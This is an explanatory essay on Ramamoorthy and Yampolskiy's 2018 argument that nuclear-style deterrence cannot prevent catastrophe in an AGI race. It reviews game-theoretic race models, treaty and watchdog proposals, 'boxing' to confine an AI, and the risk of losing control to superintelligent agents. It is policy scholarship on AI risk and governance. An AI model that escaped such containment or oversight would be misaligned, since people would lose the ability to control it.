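# "Beyond MAD?": Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy on the race for AGI and the limits of nuclear-style deterrence

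## Nuclear deterrence and the first model of an AI race, to 2017

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) argued in *Beyond MAD?* that mutually assured destruction (MAD) would not be enough to avert catastrophe in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under MAD, neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. They proposed a treaty and a single worldwide AGI project in their short paper, which appeared in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. If they were right, states racing to build AGI cannot count on the kind of mutual fear that many people credit with preventing direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

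AGI here means AI able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across nearly all fields. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy linked the two through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AGI keeps improving itself until it passes human level by an unpredictable margin. They left a detailed discussion of MAD out of scope, so judging their claim requires going back to the nuclear strategists.

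### Why a second strike deters

If two hostile states keep all their nuclear bombers at a few airfields, whichever attacks first may destroy the other's bombers on the ground and escape retaliation. Each side then has a reason to attack, and to do it soon, because it knows the other can see the same opportunity. If both states instead keep their weapons on submarines that nobody can find, an attacker can still ruin the other country, but it can't stop the reply and loses its own cities within hours, so it gains nothing by going first. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability, and MAD holds when both sides have one.

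Owning nuclear bombs does not guarantee that a country can retaliate after an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at the RAND Corporation, disputed the common view that it does. One journalist had written that even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that even with the ten bombers dispersed and heavily sheltered, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it was around one in a million. A retaliatory force had to meet six requirements, and an enemy could target whichever the force seemed least able to meet. It had to run affordably in peacetime without accidents or false alarms, survive the attack, get the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters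 and evacuation.

By the late 1960s the United States had spent heavily on nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after a surprise first strike. His speech *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) listed 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, another 656 launchers on 41 submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara also insisted that the threat be credible, which meant the other side had to believe both that the weapons would survive and that the Americans would use them.

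The standoff also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because the Cold War mostly met them. The victim has to know who attacked, because the threat of retaliation won't deter an attacker who expects someone else to be blamed. This can fail even with missiles, since a launch from a submarine may be hard to trace. Each side also needs a rough count of the other's weapons to judge whether its own force would survive an attack. Finally, it helps to have few players. A third gives each side a second arsenal to watch and another possible attacker, and a force sized to deter one rival may frighten the other.

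Change also has to be slow enough for a state to repair a weakness before its rival can exploit it. Wohlstetter gave an example of how quickly an assessment could become outdated. In a 1956 book, the physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, which made Blackett's calculations about the safety of bomber bases worthless. The attacks that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared from an AGI, on economies, power grids and communications, would strain most of these conditions at once.

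### How much of the peace MAD explains

No state has made a nuclear strike since 1945, and conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been exceedingly rare, as Avey (2023) notes in a review of recent scholarship. Scholars disagree about how much of this MAD explains. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller argued that a third world war would probably not have happened even without nuclear weapons. Both superpowers remembered the Second World War, were fairly content with what they had won in it, and believed that a small war could grow into an intolerable one. Soviet leaders also had good reason to fear American industry, which had supplied them with more than 400,000 trucks during the war. Mueller suggested that if they had overrun Western Europe, they would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, holding their gains and waiting for the American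 economy to mobilise.

The scholars Avey reviewed criticize the theory on different grounds. They accept that nuclear weapons make major war less likely, but point out that the superpowers kept racing for better arsenals long after MAD should have made this pointless. They argue that the racing made sense because improvements in accuracy and sensors can erode a second-strike capability that once looked secure. An essay from the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* states more bluntly that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war". That seems right, since there has been only one Cold War and there is no comparison case without the bomb. The long peace is therefore only weak evidence that MAD works, and even weaker evidence that something like it would work for AGI.

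There were also close calls. On 9 November 1979 warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, and eight minutes later NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the warning to a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack, which a technician had put into a NORAD computer by mistake. People doubted the warning because the radar sites detected no missiles and because relations with Moscow were calm, a reason they would not have had in a crisis.

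### Two games: building weapons and using them

The phrase "arms race" covers two problems that game theory helps to separate. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice, even though everyone may dislike the outcome.

Building weapons is usually a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a state that has one can take 2 from a rival that does not. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses the 1 it spent. Each state is therefore better off by 1 if it builds, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up at -1 instead of 0.

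Using the weapons can be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and defection if the other defects. (The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together, or desert one another to chase a hare.) Suppose each side has a second strike, but a first strike would blunt it somewhat. Illustrative payoffs for one side might be:

| | The other side refrains | The other side strikes |
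|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | -5 |
| **Strike** | -2 | -4 |

A state that strikes a peaceful rival loses 2, because the rival retaliates, so a state that expects peace refrains. A state that expects an attack strikes too, because it loses 4 if it strikes and 5 if it waits. It is therefore an equilibrium for both states to refrain, and also for both to strike. With these numbers, a state should refrain as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below two in three.

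The gap between -4 and -5 is the penalty for waiting. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling called the resulting danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university notes, measures instability by multiplying the two sides' penalties. If weapons become more vulnerable, so that the payoff for waiting is -10 instead of -5, a one-in-four suspicion of attack is enough to make a state strike. If they become perfectly survivable, the penalty disappears and neither side has a reason to strike first even when it expects an attack, which is Wohlstetter's point about survivability in another form.

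The remedies differ too. A pact against building weapons needs enforcement because each side gains by cheating, while a pact against using them mainly needs each side to be confident that the other won't.

### Racing to the precipice

In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of a race to build AI. They assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful, and asked how much safety competing teams would give up to build it first.

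The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c - s builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 - e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

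A larger µ makes skill matter more compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which equals the whole range of skill at µ = 1 but only a tenth of it at µ = 10.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes its own AI more dangerous by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, which happens at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 - µ/(en) when µ is below en, and 0 otherwise.

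With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning and so expects to suffer from its own recklessness only one time in five. With two teams, halving the enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the risk to 0, but that value is right at the edge of the zero-risk range, and at e = 0.6 the risk is already about 17%.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. In one version each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, and in another everyone knows everything. At µ = 1 their formulas give these risks of disaster:

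| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. To see why, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The runner-up can still win by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's. It will do so unless the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/e, where overtaking would require so little safety that the runner-up prefers to lose. So the leader cuts to exactly that level. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The average gap between two random draws from 0 to 1 is a third, which gives the 67%.

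A team that doesn't know where it stands might already be ahead, so cutting corners could spoil a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is behind doesn't face that risk, so its threat to gamble is much stronger and the leader has to respond to it.

The effect of adding teams varies more than the table shows. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors. At µ = 10 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of about 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five.

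These percentages aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured µ or e for real laboratories or states, and the model trades safety for speed at a fixed rate that Armstrong and colleagues chose for simplicity. It also leaves out most of what makes MAD work, because a team can't decline to race, retaliate, or interfere with a rival's project. Later modellers added such moves. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), for example, the United States and China can sabotage each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the prospect of causing the disaster itself restrains a team. That is enough in some cases, as the 0% in the table shows, but not when the rivals are bitter and the race is close.

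Armstrong and colleagues used the model to recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, and merging teams into joint projects, all of which lower either enmity or the number of competitors. The information result is harder to act on. They suggested that teams might share more where enmity and µ are both low, and keep their knowledge secret where either is higher, but conceded that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The information result also fits poorly with the nuclear precedent, because MAD is more stable when each side can count the other's missiles, whereas in this model rivals who can measure each other's progress take more risks.

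## The 2018 paper: its argument and its proposals

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cited the 2013 model for its warning that rivals in a hurry would cut corners on safety, but their argument about deterrence doesn't depend on it. They started from a fairly hopeful case, in which people keep control of the AGIs they build, and claimed that even then MAD "would not be sufficient to avert catastrophe".

They gave two reasons: AGI would be more complex than earlier weapons, and it would give the people controlling it new capabilities. They never explained how complexity weakens deterrence, so their argument depends on their examples of new capabilities. A belligerent state might use its AGI to calculate the best way to ruin a rival's economy, however powerful the rival was. It might spread code around the world that could seize or shut down power grids and communication networks. An AGI with internet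 access could also block communications in a chosen region, or feed people false information.

Much of this could happen without a war. People who talked about an AI arms race usually meant autonomous weapons. Citing Clausewitz's remark that war continues politics by other means, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy argued that a state with an AGI would have the upper hand in negotiations and other disputes well before it used such weapons.

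Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy made their whole argument in a few paragraphs and never said which part of nuclear deterrence would fail. They also called the nuclear peace "unstable" and credited it partly to non-proliferation efforts. So they didn't think fear of retaliation had been enough even for nuclear weapons, which makes their claim about AGI less of a break with the past than their title suggests.

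### Who would be racing

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expected states, companies and rogue groups to try to build AGI. In their most optimistic scenario, a single state gets an "oracle", an AGI that answers questions but can't act in the world, and uses its advice to help countries cooperate. They thought this unlikely at a time when voters in many countries were electing nationalists. A state that cared more about influence would gain a "potentially incalculable advantage", so several states would chase it. They predicted catastrophe unless progress on global coordination kept the balance of power stable.

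Companies were already building the leading AI systems in 2018, and the rewards for being first would tempt some of them to compromise on safety. The paper compares this to NASA before the Challenger disaster, when managers and engineers disagreed about how risky the space shuttle was.

The rogue actors are individuals or small groups with no national or corporate agenda. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy pointed to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted computers worldwide even though its makers seemed poorly organised, and asked readers to imagine hackers releasing an AGI instead. They accepted that such groups might lack the resources to build one, but thought it unwise to count on that.

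### The conditions of MAD, one by one

The following comparison of these dangers with the conditions that make MAD work is a reconstruction. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy did not make this comparison or draw its conclusions.

The most important condition is a second strike, and almost nothing in their examples would prevent one. A country with no electricity and a ruined economy can still have missile submarines at sea, so it can still destroy its attacker's cities. Their point about communications is the most relevant, because an AGI that can block or forge messages might stop the order to retaliate, but they didn't apply it to nuclear command. To show that AGI defeats a second strike, they would have had to argue that it could find the submarines, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down their missiles. Whether AGI could do any of this was still an open question seven years later,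 when Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considered whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors.

The threat to retaliate also has to be believable, and the paper's reasons for doubting MAD are stronger on this point. Few people would believe that a government would start a nuclear war over a banking collapse, particularly one that built up over months. Draper (2020) notes in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* that a cyber operation that badly harms an economy does not usually count in law as an armed attack that would justify a military defence. An attacker could therefore do great harm without doing anything that people expect to bring nuclear retaliation. This supports the claim that MAD is not sufficient, but MAD always had this limit.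 Nuclear weapons did not prevent the Vietnam War, in which more than three million people died by Draper's count.

MAD depends on both sides having great destructive power, so such power does not by itself undermine deterrence. If two states each have an AGI that can black out the other, each has a reason to leave the other's power grid alone. Deterrence in kind would fail only if one state had an AGI and its rival had none, or if an attack disabled the victim's AGI before it could respond. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy came close to the first case when they described the advantage a single state would gain, but their sentence about MAD refers to "AGIs" in the plural.

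Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy said little about whether a victim could identify its attacker, although their examples raise the problem. Code that spreads worldwide doesn't show who released it. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. An attacker that can expect months of doubt about its identity has less reason to fear retaliation.

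Counting a rival's weapons would also be harder, because a state could double its stock by copying files. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy note that an AGI would be much easier to reproduce than earlier disruptive technologies, but they make this point only when discussing the treaty. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 Foresight Institute meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues add that satellites can watch nuclear sites, while dangerous uses of AI are hard to tell apart from civilian ones.

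The paper's strongest argument is about the number and kind of players. MAD developed between two governments that had cities to protect. A rogue group has none, so there may be nothing to threaten. Companies are a less clear case, because they have offices, staff and data centres in countries whose governments can regulate them or be held responsible for them.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy mentioned an intelligence explosion in their introduction, noting that most AI researchers were unsure it would happen, but they didn't use the idea in their argument about MAD, which it would have strengthened. Draper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's review of six twentieth-century technology races, in which the runner-up trailed by between one month and five years. Nuclear rivals could tolerate such gaps because an arsenal takes years to build. If an AGI can improve itself greatly within weeks, even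 a one-month lead might be decisive.

A fast race would also make waiting dangerous again. Duettmann and colleagues argue that the closer one state gets to AGI, the stronger its rivals' incentive to stop it, "potentially at all costs", and that mere suspicion could be enough. A promise that the AGI will benefit everyone wouldn't reassure those rivals much, because nobody knows how to prove such a promise. A nuclear power that expects to be helpless next year has a reason to attack this year, even if its submarines are safe today. This argument against relying on MAD is missing from the 2018 paper, though it is stronger than the one about attacks on power grids.

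### Why people would have to agree first

AI researchers use "value alignment" for the problem of making an AI's goals compatible with human ones. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy objected that human groups aren't aligned with one another well enough to make it very unlikely that their actions will endanger everyone. Their examples were the failure to coordinate on climate policy and the near-impossibility of universal nuclear disarmament. They wanted work on aligning human groups to start alongside work on aligning AGI, or even before it.

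The examples show conflicting incentives more than conflicting values. Two governments can want the same climate and still both burn coal, because each saves money by letting the other cut emissions. *Global, selective, or both?*, a 2026 article on AI governance, likewise treats AI arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which one country's decision to build AI weapons gives the rest a reason to follow. If the problem is incentives, a treaty with inspections and penalties could work even between states that disagree about nearly everything else, whereas if it is conflicting values, states would have to settle some very old arguments before they could cooperate.

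### One AGI for the whole world

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy concluded that an AI arms race probably "cannot be stopped, only managed". They proposed several layers of protection so that if one failed, another might hold.

Their preferred plan was a single project, under a new United Nations agency, to build "the world's first and only AGI". Countries would contribute resources equitably, and the project would impose safety requirements at every level. They modeled it on the International Space Station, which former rivals in the space race had built and run together.

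Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed that all UN members first ratify a Benevolent AGI Treaty. It would make AGI a global public good, with equal shares of the risks and benefits, and would rule out monopolies. They suggested basing it on the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference on beneficial AI. Under one of those principles, states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. A commentator quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), which organised the conference, complained that this had no "operational form", since each side in a race can blame the other and go on improving its weapons. A treaty built on the principles would have to turn them into duties that an inspector could check, and the 2018 paper contains no draft of such duties.

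Equal shares of the benefits would be hard to guarantee even inside a joint project. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy discussed a mathematical result by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that two parties build together. Each party expects its own beliefs to prove correct, so both can accept a deal that gives more weight to whichever party predicts better. As evidence comes in, the machine increasingly serves the better-informed party. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy worried that a country with better information could therefore get more of the benefits, and that one partner might deliberately mislead another.

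They also warned that the project would need better coordination than the space station has, and that someone might copy the AGI. To keep unauthorised groups from reproducing it, they called for research on combining the joint project with "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can't act on the outside world.

The space station is a weaker precedent than this suggests. Duettmann and colleagues pointed out that losing the space race meant losing some pride and military advantage, whereas falling behind on AGI could be catastrophic, so members would be much more tempted to leave a joint project. The station also attracts partners because together they can outspend anyone who stays out. If small groups could afford to build AGI, joining would offer less. Duettmann and colleagues admitted that nobody knew the cost and that it might be very high, which would make the comparison stronger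 on this point.

A more basic difference is that the International Space Station never had to be the only space station. Its partners kept their own space programmes, as Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy acknowledged, and China, which isn't a partner, built its own station without harming the international one. But a second AGI outside the joint project would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

### A watchdog, an industry body and a "Nanny AI"

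Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a global watchdog for a world that isn't ready for such cooperation, "namely, our world". The watchdog would track AGI programmes run by states and companies, and try to find rogue ones, which they expected to be harder. It could legally intercept, freeze or end any programme that broke the treaty, in any country, but would have no authority over anything else. They suggested that it learn from the International Atomic Energy Agency and draw on member states' intelligence services, while staying independent of those states' national interests.

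Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought the watchdog less likely to come about than the joint project, because it is easier to get people to build something together than to set up a body that tells everyone else what not to do. That seems right, but it means the watchdog, the fallback for a divided world, needs more agreement than the joint project. Both also depend on the same treaty, which underlies the joint project and serves as the watchdog's charter, so if states refuse to ratify it, both fail.

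MAD would make the watchdog's orders hard to enforce against nuclear powers. If it ordered the United States or China to end a programme and the government refused, nobody could safely use force, because either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons even after being attacked. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy had also praised an argument by the risk researcher Seth Baum that bans can backfire by making the forbidden work more attractive. Baum preferred to change the culture of research, so that scientists want to build safe systems and look down on dangerous ones. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy found this promising, but didn't reconcile it with their proposal for a watchdog that could shut down laboratories.

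Companies might act sooner than governments. The paper suggests a consortium for safe AGI, such as the existing Partnership on AI. It also suggests a standards organisation, which Yampolskiy and a co-author had proposed earlier, to set strict rules on safety and risk management. But laboratories in many countries could build AGI, and some might ignore the rules unless a public authority had the legal power to stop them. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also expected that states would need to be involved in writing the standards.

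Nine months later, Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* reached a similar conclusion with a simple game. Two companies can cooperate or race in secret. If both do the same thing, each makes $87.5 billion. If only one races, it makes $175 billion and the other loses $585 billion. Worley calculated that an industry body would need to threaten penalties of more than $380 billion to make cooperation the better choice.

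That figure assumes each company thinks its rival is equally likely to race or cooperate. With the same payoffs, a penalty of only $87.5 billion is enough to keep a company cooperating if it trusts its rival, but it takes $672.5 billion if the company expects its rival to race. These dollar amounts are far too low, because Worley put the yearly output of the G20 economies at $64 billion when it is tens of trillions. Worley doubted that an industry body could manage alone, partly because armies might be racing too, and suggested pairing it with an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN.

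The last proposal was a "Nanny AI", an idea the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had discussed in 2012. In the 2018 version, it would monitor AGI development worldwide and delay every programme until people had dealt with the problems of safety and coordination. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy said only that this had risks of its own. One is that a system able to find and hold back every AGI project on Earth might have to be close to an AGI itself, in which case states would have the same reasons to race for control of it.

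### Does openness make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, which seems to conflict with the case for a transparent global project. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy addressed this by arguing that the danger arises only if nations are seeking strategic advantage, and that an open effort for everyone's benefit should improve safety.

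The model partly supports them. For two teams at µ = 1, as in the earlier table of risks, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67% risk of disaster at maximum enmity if the teams know each other's capabilities. Reducing enmity to 0.1 lowers that risk to about 10%. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk at this lower enmity is about 39%, so teams on good terms are better off sharing what they know than keeping it private. The risk is lowest, at 0%, when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. If the teams merge, they have no rival and, in the model, no reason to cut safety.

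But the reply holds only if the enmity has gone, which is what the treaty is supposed to achieve. The same paper predicts that several states would seek "unprecedented strategic advantage" through AGI. If one of them stayed outside, it could see from an open project exactly how far it had to go, while keeping its own progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues didn't model such one-sided knowledge.

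A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, narrows the original worry with a model in which rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover that they are close. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. In other races openness helps, even between rivals who haven't made peace. This is a better defence of transparency than the one in the 2018 paper, but it fails if a slight lead in AGI is enough to settle the race.

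### Early reception

The first response was a white paper by Duettmann and colleagues, who included Yampolskiy himself and Stuart Armstrong. They summarised the treaty and the watchdog, and described the plan as a collaboration "among leading industrial nations", which is easier to imagine than the original demand that every UN member ratify the treaty. They also compared the watchdog to an earlier idea for a global council on AI safety, and repeated a warning that the council's resolutions would have no force without an efficient way to make decisions and incentives to obey them.

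In 2020, Draper cited the Benevolent AGI Treaty as one way to make a beneficial AGI more likely, then proposed a Universal Global Peace Treaty instead. Under it, states would formally stop declaring war and try to end their existing conflicts, including civil wars that might spread. The peace treaty would also aim to prevent a pre-emptive war against an emerging superintelligence, a danger the 2018 treaty didn't address.

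Draper looked back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to ban atomic weapons and put nuclear energy under UN control. The plan failed and the Cold War followed. Draper hoped that a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, expected between about 2025 and 2035, would give states another chance to agree on a lasting peace, but conceded that the strategy could not cope with non-state actors.

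## Race models since 2018: does a shared catastrophe deter?

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy argued that MAD would fail even if people kept control of the AGIs they built. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add the risk of losing control to two older dangers of arms races, falling behind a rival and starting a war. They argue that a race could leave humanity's future to agents far more intelligent than people, in which case everyone would lose, including the winner.

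That danger might hold states back, as fear of retaliation does under MAD. A state might decide not to deploy a risky AGI because it could ruin that state along with everyone else. This kind of deterrence would avoid some of MAD's weaknesses, since nobody would have to identify a culprit or make a threat believable. Whether it would work depends mostly on what a state expects its rival to do in the meantime.

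### Why the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. The AGI turns out safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the first state to deploy (the leader) gets most of the value and the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, both lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

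- Leader: (1 - S)πV - (1 - π)D - I
- Follower: SπV - (1 - π)D

A state deploys when its expected payoff from leading is higher than from following. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 - π)D, is the same whether it leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. The state deploys once V exceeds I/((1 - 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose π = 0.5, I = 1 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. The threshold is then 2. If V is 5 and D is 10, the leader expects to lose 3.5 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each state would rather lead. If D rises to 100, the expected losses are 48.5 and 50, so leading is still better by 1.5.

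Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and a state that doesn't strike gets 0 because the peace continues. It strikes only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 - π)D)/π, which rises with D:

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Prize that triggers AGI deployment | Prize that triggers a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

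A secure second strike makes π small and raises the nuclear threshold much further. At π = 0.01 and D = 10, the threshold is 1,090.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for values of V at which a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The region begins at the preemption threshold of 2 and ends at the survival threshold, where the leader's own expected payoff reaches zero. With S = 0 the survival threshold has the same formula as the nuclear one, so the region runs from 2 to 12 when D is 10, and from 2 to 102 when D is 100. (Tan's Proposition 3 has a sign slip. The gap that widens with D is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, not the reverse.)

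The formulas match because the two cases differ only in what a state gets by waiting. Tan assumes that a nuclear power's rival also waits, which gives a payoff of 0, and that an AGI developer's rival goes ahead, which gives -(1 - π)D. If the AGI developer's rival would also wait, the threshold there would be 12 or 102 as well. So the contrast comes partly from assuming a patient rival in one case and an impatient one in the other, and nuclear powers can face impatient rivals too, as Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack shows. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which a state should take its rival's acceleration for granted.

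The result gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival, because the catastrophe now affects its decision by pushing it to hurry. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. With D = 10 and S = 0, its threshold falls to zero, so it would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to keep the rival from deploying a riskier one.

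### Charging the leader or sharing the prize

Tan's first remedy imposes a cost on the leader alone. Before deploying, a developer would post collateral in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D is enough to make the leader as cautious as a planner who counts both states' losses. In the example with D = 10, a liability of 20 raises the threshold from 2 to 22, while a liability of 4 raises it to 6.

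Tan wants a developer to forfeit its collateral for deploying without a certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong, but under Tan's formula the developer loses it only if the AGI proves unsafe. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and that a leader might willingly forfeit a smaller sum in return for total dominance. The scheme also needs someone to collect the collateral. A government can demand it from a company, but Tan's players are sovereign states, so the scheme has the same problem as the 2018 watchdog.

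Sharing the prize reduces the gain from being first. With the same numbers, the preemption threshold is 4 if the follower gets a quarter of the value, 10 if it gets 40%, and 100 if it gets 49%. The threshold grows without limit as S approaches one half, because a state that will get half of the value anyway has no reason to incur I to be first. This supports the equal shares in the Benevolent AGI Treaty, and Tan suggests a similar agreement to redistribute the gains. But the follower would have to trust the leader to hand over the follower's share even after the leader had enough power to refuse.

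The follower's share has to reach about 45% to close the suicide region when D is 10, and 49.5% when D is 100.

Tan predicts that a smaller AI disaster, which some people expect to frighten governments into cooperating, would do little by itself, because states would raise their estimates of D and D cancels. The disaster could help if it led states to adopt liability or prize-sharing. It might also help by convincing each state that its rival was frightened enough to stop, but Tan rules this out by assuming that the rival advances.

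### If the rival might hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it, but a country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the catastrophic risks.

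If a country accelerates while its rival stays at baseline, it adds (0.5 - x)(A - B) to its expected prize but subtracts c from its payoff. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It has the structure of a stag hunt, so joint restraint and joint acceleration are both equilibria.

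For illustration, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 2. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Raising c from 1 to 3 removes the temptation to accelerate alone. But if the rival is accelerating, a country's payoff is 2 higher if it accelerates too, whether c is 1 or 3, because it incurs c either way. Tan's cancellation therefore also occurs in the RAND game, but only when the rival accelerates.

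Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from weaker AI. If each must stick to one pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

((1 - p)/p) × ((0.5 - x)(A - B) - c) < C - F

where C is the interim return from joint restraint and F is the return from accelerating alone. With c = 1 and p = 0.9, C has to exceed F by about 0.11 per round. That looks like a small requirement, but a country that accelerates alone would probably have better products to sell, which would make F larger than C.

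Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can punish cheating. Under a "grim trigger", both countries hold back until one accelerates, then both accelerate in every later round. Suppose that c = 1 and that each country's payoff per round is 1.2 under joint restraint and 1 under joint acceleration, while a country accelerating alone gets 3. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, holding back is worth 16.8 and accelerating is worth 16, so both countries can sustain restraint. At 50%, the values are 7.2 and 8, so each country does better by accelerating.

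The grim trigger is the nearest thing to retaliation in this model. It is weakest when AGI is close, because little time is left to punish cheating, whereas a missile submarine can still retaliate after the enemy has made its decisive move. The grim trigger also works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

### The stag hunt argument

Hunter Ash, a defender of racing, argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building an AGI and "firing" it are the same action. Ash reasoned that if a rival secretly built an AGI and kept control of it, nobody could build another in response, and concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%.

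In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen replied that the chance could be much lower. In Papenhausen's model, each state either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner keeps control, it gets W and the loser gets L, which equals −W. If the winner loses control, both get D, which is now negative.

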